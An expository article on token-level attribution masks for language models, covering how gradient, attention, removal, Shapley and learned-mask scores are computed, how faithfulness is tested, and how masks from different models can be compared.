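# Consistency of token-level attribution masks across language models and datasets

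## What is an attribution mask over a prompt?

An attribution mask marks the positions in a prompt that most influenced a language model's output. If a model labels a film review "positive", the mask might include "wonderful" but not "the" or "was". Researchers derive masks from attribution scores, which assign one number to each position, and use the masks to audit models, debug prompts and shorten long prompts. Two models that give the same answer to the same prompt may depend on different words, so researchers have to measure this separately.

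Auditing is the clearest reason to want a mask. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) scores every word of two requests for legal advice. The model's answer to one request depends most on the alleged crime, as it should, but its answer to the other depends on the person's name, which has no bearing on the law. The second answer might look reasonable, and only the scores would prompt an auditor to look further.

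### The model and its inputs

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that takes a context and returns a probability for each possible next word. In its illustration, the context "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The model can be written as a function f that takes a sequence x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and returns a probability distribution f(x) over a fixed vocabulary. To produce a whole answer, the software picks a word from that distribution, appends it to the context and runs the function again. Each generated word therefore becomes an input to the next step, which complicates attribution.

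The items in the sequence are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into them. English tokens mostly correspond to words, often with the preceding space attached. Tokens tend to be smaller in other languages, and Jurafsky and Martin count 27 in a 12-word German title. Tokenizers also differ between model families. A word that is one token in one model may be two in another, so two masks over the same text can differ in length.

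Four further terms recur in the literature on masks.

- An embedding is the list of numbers that stands for a token inside the model.
- A logit is the raw score the model computes for one vocabulary entry before a function called softmax turns all the logits into probabilities.
- An attention head is a component of the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models. At each position, a head spreads weights that sum to one over that position and the earlier ones, and these weights control how much information it takes from each.
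- A gradient is the rate at which a chosen output, say the logit of "positive", changes as an embedding moves slightly.

Token scores can be computed from attention weights or gradients, but both require access to the model's internals. Someone without that access can still change the prompt and see how the answer changes. Rauba and colleagues do this by replacing a token with one of similar meaning, sampling many answers to the original and altered prompts, and comparing the two sets. They need many answers because a model that samples its words will give varying answers even to the same prompt.

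### From scores to a mask

Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) turn sentiment analysis into next-word prediction by having the model complete a prompt that says the sentiment of a given sentence "is:". A shorter prompt of this kind is "The film was slow but wonderful. Sentiment:", to which a model answers "positive". The table gives each token's leave-one-out score, which is how much the log-probability of "positive" falls when that token is removed from the prompt. The scores are invented for illustration.

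| Token | Score | Continuous mask | Binary mask: score above 0 | Binary mask: top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| was | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| slow | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |
| but | 0.35 | 0.18 | 1 | 0 |
| wonderful | 1.90 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| . | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentiment | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |
| : | 0.40 | 0.21 | 1 | 1 |

The score column lists real numbers, which can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale. A continuous mask converts such scores into weights between 0 and 1. Here, negative scores were set to 0 and all scores were then divided by the largest. A binary mask contains only ones and zeros. *DiffuMask* (2026), a method for shortening prompts, uses a binary mask with one digit per prompt token, 1 to keep the token and 0 to remove it. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for explanations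 of text classifiers, makes the same distinction between "soft" scoring and "hard" selection.

The two binary columns look quite different, although they come from the same scores. A threshold at zero marks seven of the nine tokens, and the number it marks varies from text to text. A top-k rule fixes that number in advance. With k = 3, the mask includes the colon, which scores 0.05 higher than "but", a gap that a little measurement noise could reverse. The mask also doesn't show that "wonderful" scores almost five times as high as the colon. Removing "slow" would make "positive" more likely. Ranking tokens by the size of their effect, regardless of direction, would put "slow" in the top three and drop the colon.

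Published work uses both rules. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) adds up the token scores within each sentence and, in its tests, keeps sentences with a total above zero. DeYoung and colleagues use top-k, setting k to the average length of the evidence that human annotators marked in each dataset. They acknowledge that converting scores to a selection requires choosing k, so they also average their results over masks of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

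Many tools skip the selection and display the scores as a heatmap. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at Google. In the paper's worked case, a developer's prompt contains several examples of restaurant advice, and the model partly recommends a quiche to a customer who cannot eat eggs. The heatmap shows high scores for one line of one example, which notes that an onion soup contains onions the customer dislikes. The next line recommends the soup anyway, probably through a copying error, and the developer corrects it. The tool sums token scores into words, sentences or paragraphs, which makes long prompts readable but can make a long passage look more important than its individual tokens warrant. Tenney and colleagues caution that most methods of this type do not predict what the model would do if the input changed,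 and they treat the scores as a guide to where a developer should look.

### Which output, and which positions?

The meaning of an attribution score depends on which output it explains and which tokens can receive credit. Nguyen (2026) makes this argument in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* with the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If every earlier token can receive credit, much of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next one. If only prompt tokens can receive credit, it moves to "black". Both maps are correct, but the first explains "noir" in terms of all the preceding text and the second in terms of the prompt alone.

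Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions with one open model and one gradient-based method. The model's own generated words received 29% of the attribution, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template's formatting tokens, much of it to the marker that opens the text. Someone debugging an invented fact in a summary could conclude from such a map that the source document played no part, even though the map does not measure whether it did. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy.

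Restricting credit to the prompt also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.63, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order. Even switching from the logit of the chosen word to its log-probability lowered the correlation to 0.57. The rankings matched only moderately, although the model, method and prompts were the same. A comparison between two models has to hold all these choices constant, or their effects will look like differences between the models.

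### Agreement, stability and faithfulness

Agreement is the similarity between the masks of different models on the same text. Suppose a second model also answers "positive" to the film prompt, and its top three tokens are "wonderful", "slow" and "but". The two models' masks share one token out of three.

Stability is how similar a single model's patterns remain across repeated runs, datasets, languages or wordings. Researchers usually cannot compare these patterns position by position, because position 6 of one review does not correspond to position 6 of another. Instead, they compare measures that carry over between texts, such as the share of influence that falls on punctuation or on instructions. Terminology varies. The survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), following earlier work by Ding and Koehn, uses "model consistency" when the model's configuration changes and "input consistency"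 when the input changes.

An attribution profile can agree across models yet vary between documents, or the reverse. In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) computed how much attention each token of a document receives in 67 models. On average, a model's profile correlated at 0.87 with the consensus of the other models on the same document, and at 0.02 with their consensus on a different document. They then used the same data to compute how much each head contributes. This second profile hardly changed within one model from one half of the documents to the other (0.99), but it matched only weakly between models of different architectures (0.37). Which tokens receive attention depends mainly on the text, while how much each head contributes depends on the model.

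Faithfulness is the degree to which a mask marks the tokens the model depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions by warning them of errors, but would not show which words the model depended on. In experiments with three models on a sentence-inference task, *ICE* (2026), a framework for testing explanations, found practically no correlation between an explanation's faithfulness and how well it matched the words people had marked.

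The usual test of faithfulness is to change or remove the marked tokens and check whether the output changes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) turns this into a formal definition, which requires that the scores predict the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance, and that the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. The second condition matters because removing tokens may produce a sentence unlike anything the model has seen, and the output may then change as much because the input is unusual as because a particular word is missing. No test observes the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results, and it treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

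Agreement between models' masks is doubtful evidence that the masks are faithful. Treating it as evidence relies on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, which Jacovi and Goldberg find behind much of the field's practice. Under this assumption, a method that gives different explanations for models with identical decisions must be unfaithful. But one model might answer "positive" because of "wonderful" alone, and another because praise after "but" usually settles a review, so faithful masks for the two models should differ.

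Masks can also agree without being faithful. In *ICE*, 18 of the 56 English deletion tests gave worse results than choosing tokens at random. Most of these failures involved gradient scores, which ranked function words at the start of the sentence highest, rather than the words that mattered for the task. If a scoring method favours the opening word in every model, the masks will agree very well but explain nothing. Stability across similar inputs is also limited as evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a pair of similar inputs with similar outputs but different explanations can refute a method, but that no practical number of matching pairs would prove it right.

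### Why it matters whether models agree

Operators often replace their models. If an auditor finds that a system ignores applicants' names, that finding carries over to the next model only if both models depend on the same tokens. High agreement between models would therefore make a new audit less urgent.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* that one common method needs about a thousand queries per explanation, so explaining 50 examples on OpenAI's GPT-4o would take 50,000 queries and cost more than $100. They used small open models as proxies to produce the explanations instead. They screened out unsuitable proxies and skipped inputs on which the proxy and the target model gave different answers. After this screening, the proxies' explanations were over 90% as faithful as those computed on the target itself. Liu and colleagues expect the match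 to weaken on tasks that require heavy reasoning.

Calling a token "important" can be a claim about the model or about the text. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) discuss the same ambiguity for tabular data in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They trained a model to predict mortality without giving it body mass index. One version of a standard attribution method gave that feature no credit, while another gave it some because body mass index is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues defend both versions, depending on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant needs to know what the bank's particular model responds to, whereas a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response wants to understand the disease and can use any model that captures it.

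The results of Maiorca and colleagues suggest that a language model's mask describes the text more than the model, at least for attention. The auditor's case is harder because the auditor is looking for the one model that depends on a person's name in a request for legal advice, even though nothing in the request makes the name relevant. A mask that described only the text would leave the name out.

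## How is a mask computed?

Researchers obtain attribution scores in four main ways: from gradients, from attention weights, by removing tokens, and by training a mask directly. Each method takes a model, a prompt and a fixed output, and returns one number per prompt token. The methods measure different things, so they can produce quite different masks for the same model, prompt and output.

The output stays fixed because the scores describe that output, and the model might write a different one if the prompt changed. The software feeds the original response back in after the prompt and reads off the probability of each response token. This procedure, called teacher forcing, takes one forward pass, or one run of the text through the model. A backward pass starts from a chosen output and computes its gradient with respect to every token at once. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang,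 Chuang and Madry, 2025) reports that a backward pass took roughly four times as long as a forward pass on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model.

| Method | Access to the model | Cost for a prompt of n tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | Internals | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | Internals | Usually 20 to 300 of each |
| Leave-one-out | Probabilities | n + 1 forward passes |
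| Probabilistic score | Probabilities | About n × vocabulary size forward passes |
| LIME | Probabilities | Often 32 to 256 forward passes |
| Exact Shapley values | Probabilities | 2ⁿ forward passes |
| Averaged attention | Internals | 1 forward pass |
| Learned mask | Internals | 1 forward and 1 backward pass per training step |

### Gradients

Suppose q is the logit of "positive". One forward and one backward pass give the gradient gᵢ = ∂q/∂xᵢ for each token i, where xᵢ is the token's embedding. The gradient has one entry for each entry of the embedding, and the gradient norm ‖gᵢ‖ reduces them to a single number, the gradient's length. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, add up the absolute values of the entries, while the debugging tool of Tenney and colleagues offers the Euclidean length. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian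 Scopes*, prove that the Euclidean length equals the largest change in q that a nudge of a fixed, tiny size to that embedding could cause. The norm is never negative, so it cannot show that "wonderful" makes "positive" more likely and "slow" makes it less likely.

Gradient times input gives each token a signed value, the dot product of its gradient and its embedding, gᵢ · xᵢ. This value estimates how much q would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that q changes at a constant rate along the way. A variant replaces zero with the embedding of a token that carries no meaning, which gives gᵢ · (xᵢ − x_null). *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (Wu, Tan et al., 2026) uses this variant to divide a reward model's score for a piece of reasoning among its tokens. This takes one forward and one backward pass, whereas actually swapping in the empty token would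 take a forward pass for every token.

Gradient times input assumes that the output changes at a constant rate, which can be wrong. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a counterexample equivalent to f(x) = min(x, 1). As x rises from 0 to 2, the function rises from 0 to 1, so x accounts for the entire change. But the function is flat beyond x = 1, so its gradient at x = 2 is zero and gradient times input gives x no credit. This problem, called saturation, can also arise when a language model is already almost certain of its answer, because small changes to a decisive word then barely affect the output.

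Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as the remedy. The method starts from a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and collects gradients along the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so its average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the function. In general, the scores of all inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. With text, the formula gives one number per embedding entry, and a token's score is the sum of the numbers for its entries.

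Implementations approximate the integral with an average over m points on the path, each of which requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of the correct value, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) used only five points to test integrated gradients on language models.

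The baseline is a harder choice, because every score is relative to it. For images, a black picture is a natural way to represent the absence of content. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of zeros because training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, though they acknowledged that no real input looks like this. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) describes three alternatives: the embedding of the mask token, that of the padding token, or the mean of all embeddings. It also leaves the special tokens at the start and end of the text unchanged in the baseline, so their scores are zero by construction. A map built this way cannot show the heavy attribution to formatting tokens that Nguyen measured.

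*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* avoids the problem by using a diffusion model. The model is trained to fill in masked tokens, so the mask token means "no information at this position". Models that generate text from left to right never learn such a token, and it is uncertain how they treat zeros or padding.

The points on the path cause a similar difficulty, since an embedding halfway between the baseline and "wonderful" is usually not a word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) bends the path through real words close to the straight line. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical limit from earlier work by Bilodeau and colleagues that remains even with a good path and baseline. Completeness guarantees the total of the token scores, but a method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, can still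 do no better than random guessing when researchers use it to infer how a model would respond to nearby changes in its input.

### Removing one token

Removal tests the effect of a token directly. The leave-one-out score of token i for a response R and prompt P is

LOOᵢ = log p(R | P) − log p(R | P without i)

Suppose the prompt is "I did not like the film. Sentiment:" and the response is "negative". The model gives this response a probability of 0.80 with the full prompt, 0.10 without "not", and 0.78 without "the". The score of "not" is log 0.80 − log 0.10 = log 8 ≈ 2.08, and that of "the" is log(0.80/0.78) ≈ 0.025. Because the score is the logarithm of a ratio, 2.08 means that "not" makes the response eight times as probable. The score would be the same if the probability fell from 0.008 to 0.001. (These logarithms are natural ones.)

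A prompt of n tokens needs n + 1 forward passes, which takes a lot of computation when the prompt includes long documents. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces this computation in several ways. Each shortened prompt matches the original up to the point of the removal, so storing the model's intermediate results for that stretch saves about half the computation without changing the scores. Removing whole paragraphs first, and then only sentences from the highest-scoring paragraphs, saves more. This works because a paragraph's score nearly equals the sum of its sentences' scores, with a correlation of 0.97 on one question-answering dataset. A smaller model from the same family can also replace the target model. Combined, these methods made scoring more than 300 times faster in some settings, but the last two only approximate the target model's scores.

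"Removing" a token can mean several things. Deleting it shifts every later token and may leave a broken sentence. Replacing it with a placeholder, such as a mask token or a blank, keeps the positions, but the placeholder may be rare or absent in the model's training data. Cohen-Wang and colleagues block all attention to the token. Replacing it with a plausible word keeps the text natural but introduces a new meaning, which affects the score. In "I did not like the film", replacing "not" with "really" would give "not" a high score, whereas replacing it with "never" would give it a score near zero, because the response would still be correct.

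*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* measured how unusual altered texts were for models. Models fine-tuned for the task were less sensitive to the alterations. For models trained to follow instructions, text with parts erased or masked was unlike normal input, but text with replacements written by another language model was not. Most current assistants are trained to follow instructions, so their deletion scores may partly reflect how odd the remaining text is.

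Removing one word at a time would miss redundancy even if the removal were perfect. Suppose a review calls the acting "superb" and the story "moving", and either word is enough for the answer "positive". Removing just one hardly changes the probability of that answer, so both words score close to zero.

### Averaging over every replacement

To keep the score from depending on one chosen replacement, a researcher can average over all possible replacements. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) did this for text classifiers. It used BERT, a model that predicts missing words, to estimate how likely each word was in the gap, and weighted the classifier's predictions by those probabilities. The weights came from a different model than the predictions.

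Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, derive both from the same model. Their score for the token at position μ is

A_μ = log [ p(R | P) / p(R | P₋μ) ]

where P₋μ is the prompt with the token at μ unknown. The formula resembles the leave-one-out score, but the position still exists and any word in the vocabulary might fill it. The numerator takes one forward pass. The model does not supply the denominator directly, because it predicts each token only from those before it, and here some of the known tokens come after the gap.

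The derivation has two steps. First, the denominator is an average over every word v that could fill the gap, where P⁽ᵛ⁾ is the prompt with v in that position:

p(R | P₋μ) = Σᵥ p(R | P⁽ᵛ⁾) × B(v)

The weight B(v) is the probability of v given the rest of the prompt on both sides. Second, Bayes' rule expresses this weight in terms of left-to-right probabilities:

B(v) = p(v | before) × p(after | before, v) / Σᵤ p(u | before) × p(after | before, u)

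Here "before" and "after" are the prompt tokens on either side of the gap, and u runs over the vocabulary. The model can compute both the first factor, which is how likely v is as the next word, and the second, which is how well the rest of the prompt follows from v.

The table gives a worked example for the gap in "I did … like the film. Sentiment:", assuming that only three words have noticeable weight. The numbers are invented.

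| Word in the gap | Probability after "I did" | Probability of the rest of the prompt | Product | Weight B | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.00040 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| really | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.00032 | 0.4 | 0.06 |
| quite | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.00008 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The average probability of "negative" is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.06 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.434. The score of "not" is log(0.80/0.434) ≈ 0.61, compared with 2.08 for leave-one-out. This score is lower because the original word is one of the candidates and has half of the total weight.

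The average can never be smaller than the original token's term, B × p(R | P), so the score can never exceed −log B. If the context made "not" 95% certain (B = 0.95), its score would be at most about 0.05, however much the response depended on it. The probabilistic score measures what a token adds to the rest of the prompt, so a word that the context already implies gets a low score.

A negative score means that the response would be more probable, on average, with other words in the gap. In one case from Shilpika and colleagues, a Llama model's tokenizer split the label "Passage" in two, and the second part, "age", scored below zero. The model gave more probability to a piece of the word "Sentence" in that position.

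Shilpika and colleagues stress that their method has no settings to tune, unlike LIME and several others. But its scores still depend on how plausible each replacement word is under the model. Two models that respond identically to every prompt would get different scores if they weighted the replacements differently.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation, because each position needs a forward pass for every word in the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. Shilpika and colleagues suggest summing over only the most probable words. *Double Trouble* (2021) tried a similar shortcut for the earlier classifier method, keeping the ten likeliest replacements. In a deletion test, the shortcut did about as well as the full method (0.473 against 0.478, where lower is better). However, the two sets of scores had an average correlation of only 0.72, so the masks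 differed despite performing similarly on the test.

### Removing many tokens at once

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes random combinations of tokens, which can reveal redundancy that shows up only when several tokens are removed together. Each sample is a list v of ones and zeros that marks which tokens are kept, and LIME records the probability f(v) of the response given the reduced prompt. It then fits a linear formula to the results, f(v) ≈ w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ, often with a constant added. Each coefficient wᵢ estimates token i's average contribution and serves as its score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 32 to 256 samples per example in their version.

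The formula adds up separate contributions, so it cannot represent that "like" is evidence for "positive" on its own but for "negative" after "not". Because the sampling is random, two runs on the same model can also produce different masks, especially with few samples. When the sampling drops each token with probability one half, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues do, most of the reduced prompts are fragments that no one would write.

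Shapley values, which come from game theory, replace the fitted formula with a fixed rule for sharing credit. Imagine adding the tokens one at a time in a random order and noting how much the output v changes when token i joins. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all n! orders:

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The weight is the share of token orderings in which exactly the tokens in S come before i, as explained in *Compositional RL* (2026), which applies the same formula to teams of models. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four conditions: the scores add up to the total effect, interchangeable tokens get equal scores, a token that never changes anything gets zero, and when two outputs are added, each token's scores for them are added too.

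In the film review, let v be 1 if "superb" or "moving" is present and 0 otherwise. Whichever word is added first contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each has a Shapley value of ½. Leave-one-out gave both words zero. Shapley values and integrated gradients can also differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight path. Shapley values give each variable ½, because the minimum stays at zero until both have been added. They call a preference between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

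An exact calculation needs the output for every possible subset (*TokenShapley*, 2025), and a 100-token prompt has about 10³⁰ subsets. Practical versions sample some of the orders, each of which takes about n forward passes. The model's answers also vary randomly, and *llmSHAP* (2025) compares two ways of handling this. Storing one answer per subset preserves the four conditions but makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging repeated answers gives steadier scores, but they may not add up exactly to the total.

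### Attention

The forward pass already computes attention weights, so scores based on them need little extra computation. The simplest score is the weight a token receives from the response positions, averaged over all heads and layers. Marginal attention, which Maiorca and colleagues compared across 67 models, is a score of this kind.

Some heads are more informative than others, but averaging weights them all equally. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave a small model, Phi-3.5-mini, a report of an American football game and asked for one player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 put high weight on 27, 21 and 25, the three distances mentioned in the model's response. Two other heads concentrated on apparently unrelated parts of the report. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary token.

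An attention weight also doesn't reflect the length of the vector it multiplies. The head multiplies each weight α by a value vector f(x), a transformed version of the model's representation x at that position. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) therefore measures the length of the product, ‖αf(x)‖. A token with a weight of 0.6 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.06. Ranking by weight alone would place it above a token with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2, which contributes 0.4.

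After the first layer, the position of "film" also holds information from earlier words, so attention to that position is no longer attention to that word alone. Attention rollout traces this mixing by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* that this adds up so many weak paths that noise hides the important tokens. They instead take the value from the strongest head in each layer and multiply these values across layers, so a token scores highly only if it keeps a strong link throughout.

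Lan and colleagues compared their method with rollout on 350 questions, using Llama 3.1 8B. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the scores picked out the correct answer in the passage, their method reached 0.60, rollout 0.15 and random scores 0.11. These figures come from the best generation step for each question, which inflates the results for every method. Finding the correct answer also tests plausibility more than faithfulness. But their method also beat rollout when they removed tokens and measured the effect, and it came close to a method that needs more computation and works backwards from the output.

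Cohen-Wang and colleagues learn which heads to trust. Their method, AT2, gives every head h in every layer ℓ a coefficient θ and computes

scoreᵢ = Σ over ℓ and h of θ_ℓh × attention_ℓh(i)

The coefficients are chosen to best predict the effects of removing random sets of tokens from 2,000 training examples, 32 times each. Training takes about as much compute as 64,000 forward passes, but scoring a new example then takes less than half the time of one pass. The scores were about as faithful as those from a LIME-style method with many removals per example. Coefficients from general training data worked nearly as well as those from the task itself. Each model needs its own coefficients because a particular attention head, such as head 4 in layer 19, has no counterpart in another model.

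### Learned masks

All the methods so far produce scores first and a mask second. A learned mask reverses this by searching for a small set of tokens that is enough to preserve the output. De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, called their version differentiable masking. Each token has a gate zᵢ between 0 and 1, and the model receives the embedding

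x̂ᵢ = zᵢ xᵢ + (1 − zᵢ) b

An open gate (1) lets the token through, and a closed gate (0) replaces it with b. Training also learns b, because a vector of zeros might carry information of its own. The goal is to

minimise Σᵢ 1[zᵢ ≠ 0], subject to D(y ‖ ŷ) ≤ m

Training uses a single quantity, Σᵢ 1[zᵢ ≠ 0] + λ(D − m). The sum counts the gates zᵢ that are not fully closed, D measures how far the output ŷ for the masked text departs from the original output y, and m is the tolerance. Training raises λ whenever D exceeds m.

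Gradient descent cannot minimise the number of open gates directly, because that number changes only in jumps. De Cao and colleagues therefore draw the gates at random from a distribution that gives nonzero probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1 but also allows values in between. The expected number of open gates then changes smoothly, and each token's score is the probability that its gate is not closed. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021), which masks parts of a model's internal states, rounds the gates to 0 or 1 after training. It also adds a constraint that pushes them towards those values during training, so that the rounding changes little.

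Different runs can find different masks even when training works correctly. In the film review, a mask that keeps only "superb" preserves the answer, and so does one that keeps only "moving". Both have one open gate, so they score equally on the objective, and which gate closes first is random. Two runs on the same model could therefore produce masks with no token in common.

Training can also fail to find the best mask. For sentences of up to 25 words, De Cao and colleagues compared the learned masks with those found by exhaustive search. Optimising the gates separately for each sentence found an optimal mask in 33% of cases, and an older training technique did so in 9%. The mask also depends on the sparsity penalty. A heavier penalty closes more gates, and the smaller mask it produces need not be a subset of the one produced by a lighter penalty.

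A smallest sufficient mask can be misleading even when it is unique. De Cao and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a list of digits had more 8s than 1s. An exhaustive search always kept a single digit, since one 8 alone gives the answer "more 8s". But the network was almost always right on full lists, so it must have counted both digits. They call this problem hindsight bias. A model may have used a token even if removing it leaves the answer unchanged. On a question about where a football team had practised, the same kind of search kept the answer and discarded the question.

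To fix this, they trained a small classifier on the whole dataset to predict the gates from the model's internal states, instead of optimising the gates separately for each text. The classifier cannot tailor the mask to one text by trial and error, so it can close a gate only when the internal states indicate that the token is unnecessary. On the digit task, this version spread the credit evenly over all the 8s and 1s. It was also fairly stable on film reviews, where the scores had a standard deviation of 0.05 across five runs with different random seeds.

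Arora and colleagues report that masks with a sparsity penalty remain hard to tune and unstable to train, and that each mask size needs its own training run. Their method drops the penalty. Every component has a score sᵢ, and each training step picks a random budget k and opens the gates by

zᵢ = σ(sᵢ + c_k)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and c_k is the constant that makes the gates add up to k. Because a larger budget raises every gate, the masks nest inside one another and a single run ranks all the components. Covering the same range of sizes with penalised masks cost about 50 times as much. Arora and colleagues mostly scored components inside the model, such as heads and neurons, so the gains may not carry over fully to prompt tokens. Redundancy would remain a problem in any case, since the second of two interchangeable words adds little once the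 first is in the mask.

Arora and colleagues also prove a link between the families. The gradient at the first training step is a version of gradient times input, and the scores after one step are, on average, a version of integrated gradients. With further training, the scores can reflect more than a local slope.

### One word, a contrast or a whole response

Every method above explains a number, and the choice of number can change the mask as much as the choice of method. Yin and Neubig show this with the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". When gradient times input is used to explain "barking" alone, it usually gives the most credit to the word just before, "from". That word matters because it requires a verb ending in "-ing", but "crying" or "walking" would also fit, so "from" doesn't explain why the model preferred "barking".

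A contrastive score explains the difference between the chosen word t and an alternative a. The gradient version replaces the gradient of q(t) with that of q(t) − q(a), and the removal version subtracts the effect on a from the effect on t. For the same prompt, model and answer, "dog" becomes important when the alternative is "crying", and "stop" becomes important when the alternative is "walking".

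Yin and Neubig tested this on 12 kinds of grammatical contrast, such as "themselves" against "herself", where a known earlier word determines the right form. In GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally identified that earlier word better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random ones. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between the earlier word and the form it determines. The test depends on the models using that earlier word, which is likely but not guaranteed when they choose the right form.

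*Unveiling and Manipulating Prompt Influence in Large Language Models* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) computes a contrastive score from a single forward pass, without gradients. The method measures the gap between the model's next-word probabilities for t and a after every prompt token. Each token's score is the change in that gap when the model reaches it. Credit therefore goes to the token at which the prediction shifts, even if an earlier word made the shift possible. To offset this, the paper adds a second version that starts from the last token and works backwards.

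Log-probabilities involve a contrast too, because the gradient of log p(t) equals the gradient of t's logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the logits' gradients. A word that raises the logits of all verbs equally can have a high score for the logit of "barking" but a score near zero for its log-probability. This helps explain why Nguyen's token rankings changed so much between logits and log-probabilities. Log-probabilities also saturate, because their gradient approaches zero as the probability of t approaches 1.

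Sometimes no single word is the right target. In translation, several phrasings may be equally good, and the model's choice among them is partly arbitrary. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues propose two other scores, one for each token's effect on the whole distribution over next words and one for its effect on the model's confidence. The usual measure of change in a distribution has its minimum, zero, when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero for every token. For the first score, they therefore use the curvature and measure each token's effect in the direction that alters the distribution most. In removal tests on six models and two datasets, the two scores beat established gradient methods in 10 of 12 settings.

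For a whole response, the log-probability is a sum over its tokens:

log p(R | P) = Σₜ log p(rₜ | P, r₁, …, rₜ₋₁)

A leave-one-out score for the response is therefore the sum of the scores for its individual tokens. A prompt word that makes one response token more likely and another less likely by the same amount gets a total score of zero, even though it affects both tokens. Scores also tend to be larger for longer responses because the sum has more terms.

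The alternative is to keep one set of scores per response token, which gives a table with a row for each part of the input and a column for each response token. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) builds such a table from Shapley values for models that take both images and text. The table needs no extra model runs, because one pass with teacher forcing gives the predictions at every position. It could show that a model relies on the image for its first few words and then produces the words that usually come next, a change that a score for a single answer token would miss.

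Marginal influence measures how strongly small changes in one input token affect the model's outputs at all later positions. It does not require a chosen response, so researchers can compute it for any document, including one that contains no question or request.

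## How can the masks of two models be compared?

To compare two models' masks, a researcher has to decide what the masks explain, how to match tokens when the models' tokenizers split the text differently, how to measure similarity, and what value counts as high. Each decision can change the result for the same two models.

### What has to stay the same

A comparison between two models' masks has to hold constant every choice behind the masks. Nguyen calls this set of choices the Attribution Contract. It includes the score (such as a logit or a log-probability), whatever stays fixed during the calculation, the output, the process that generates the output, and the positions that can receive credit.

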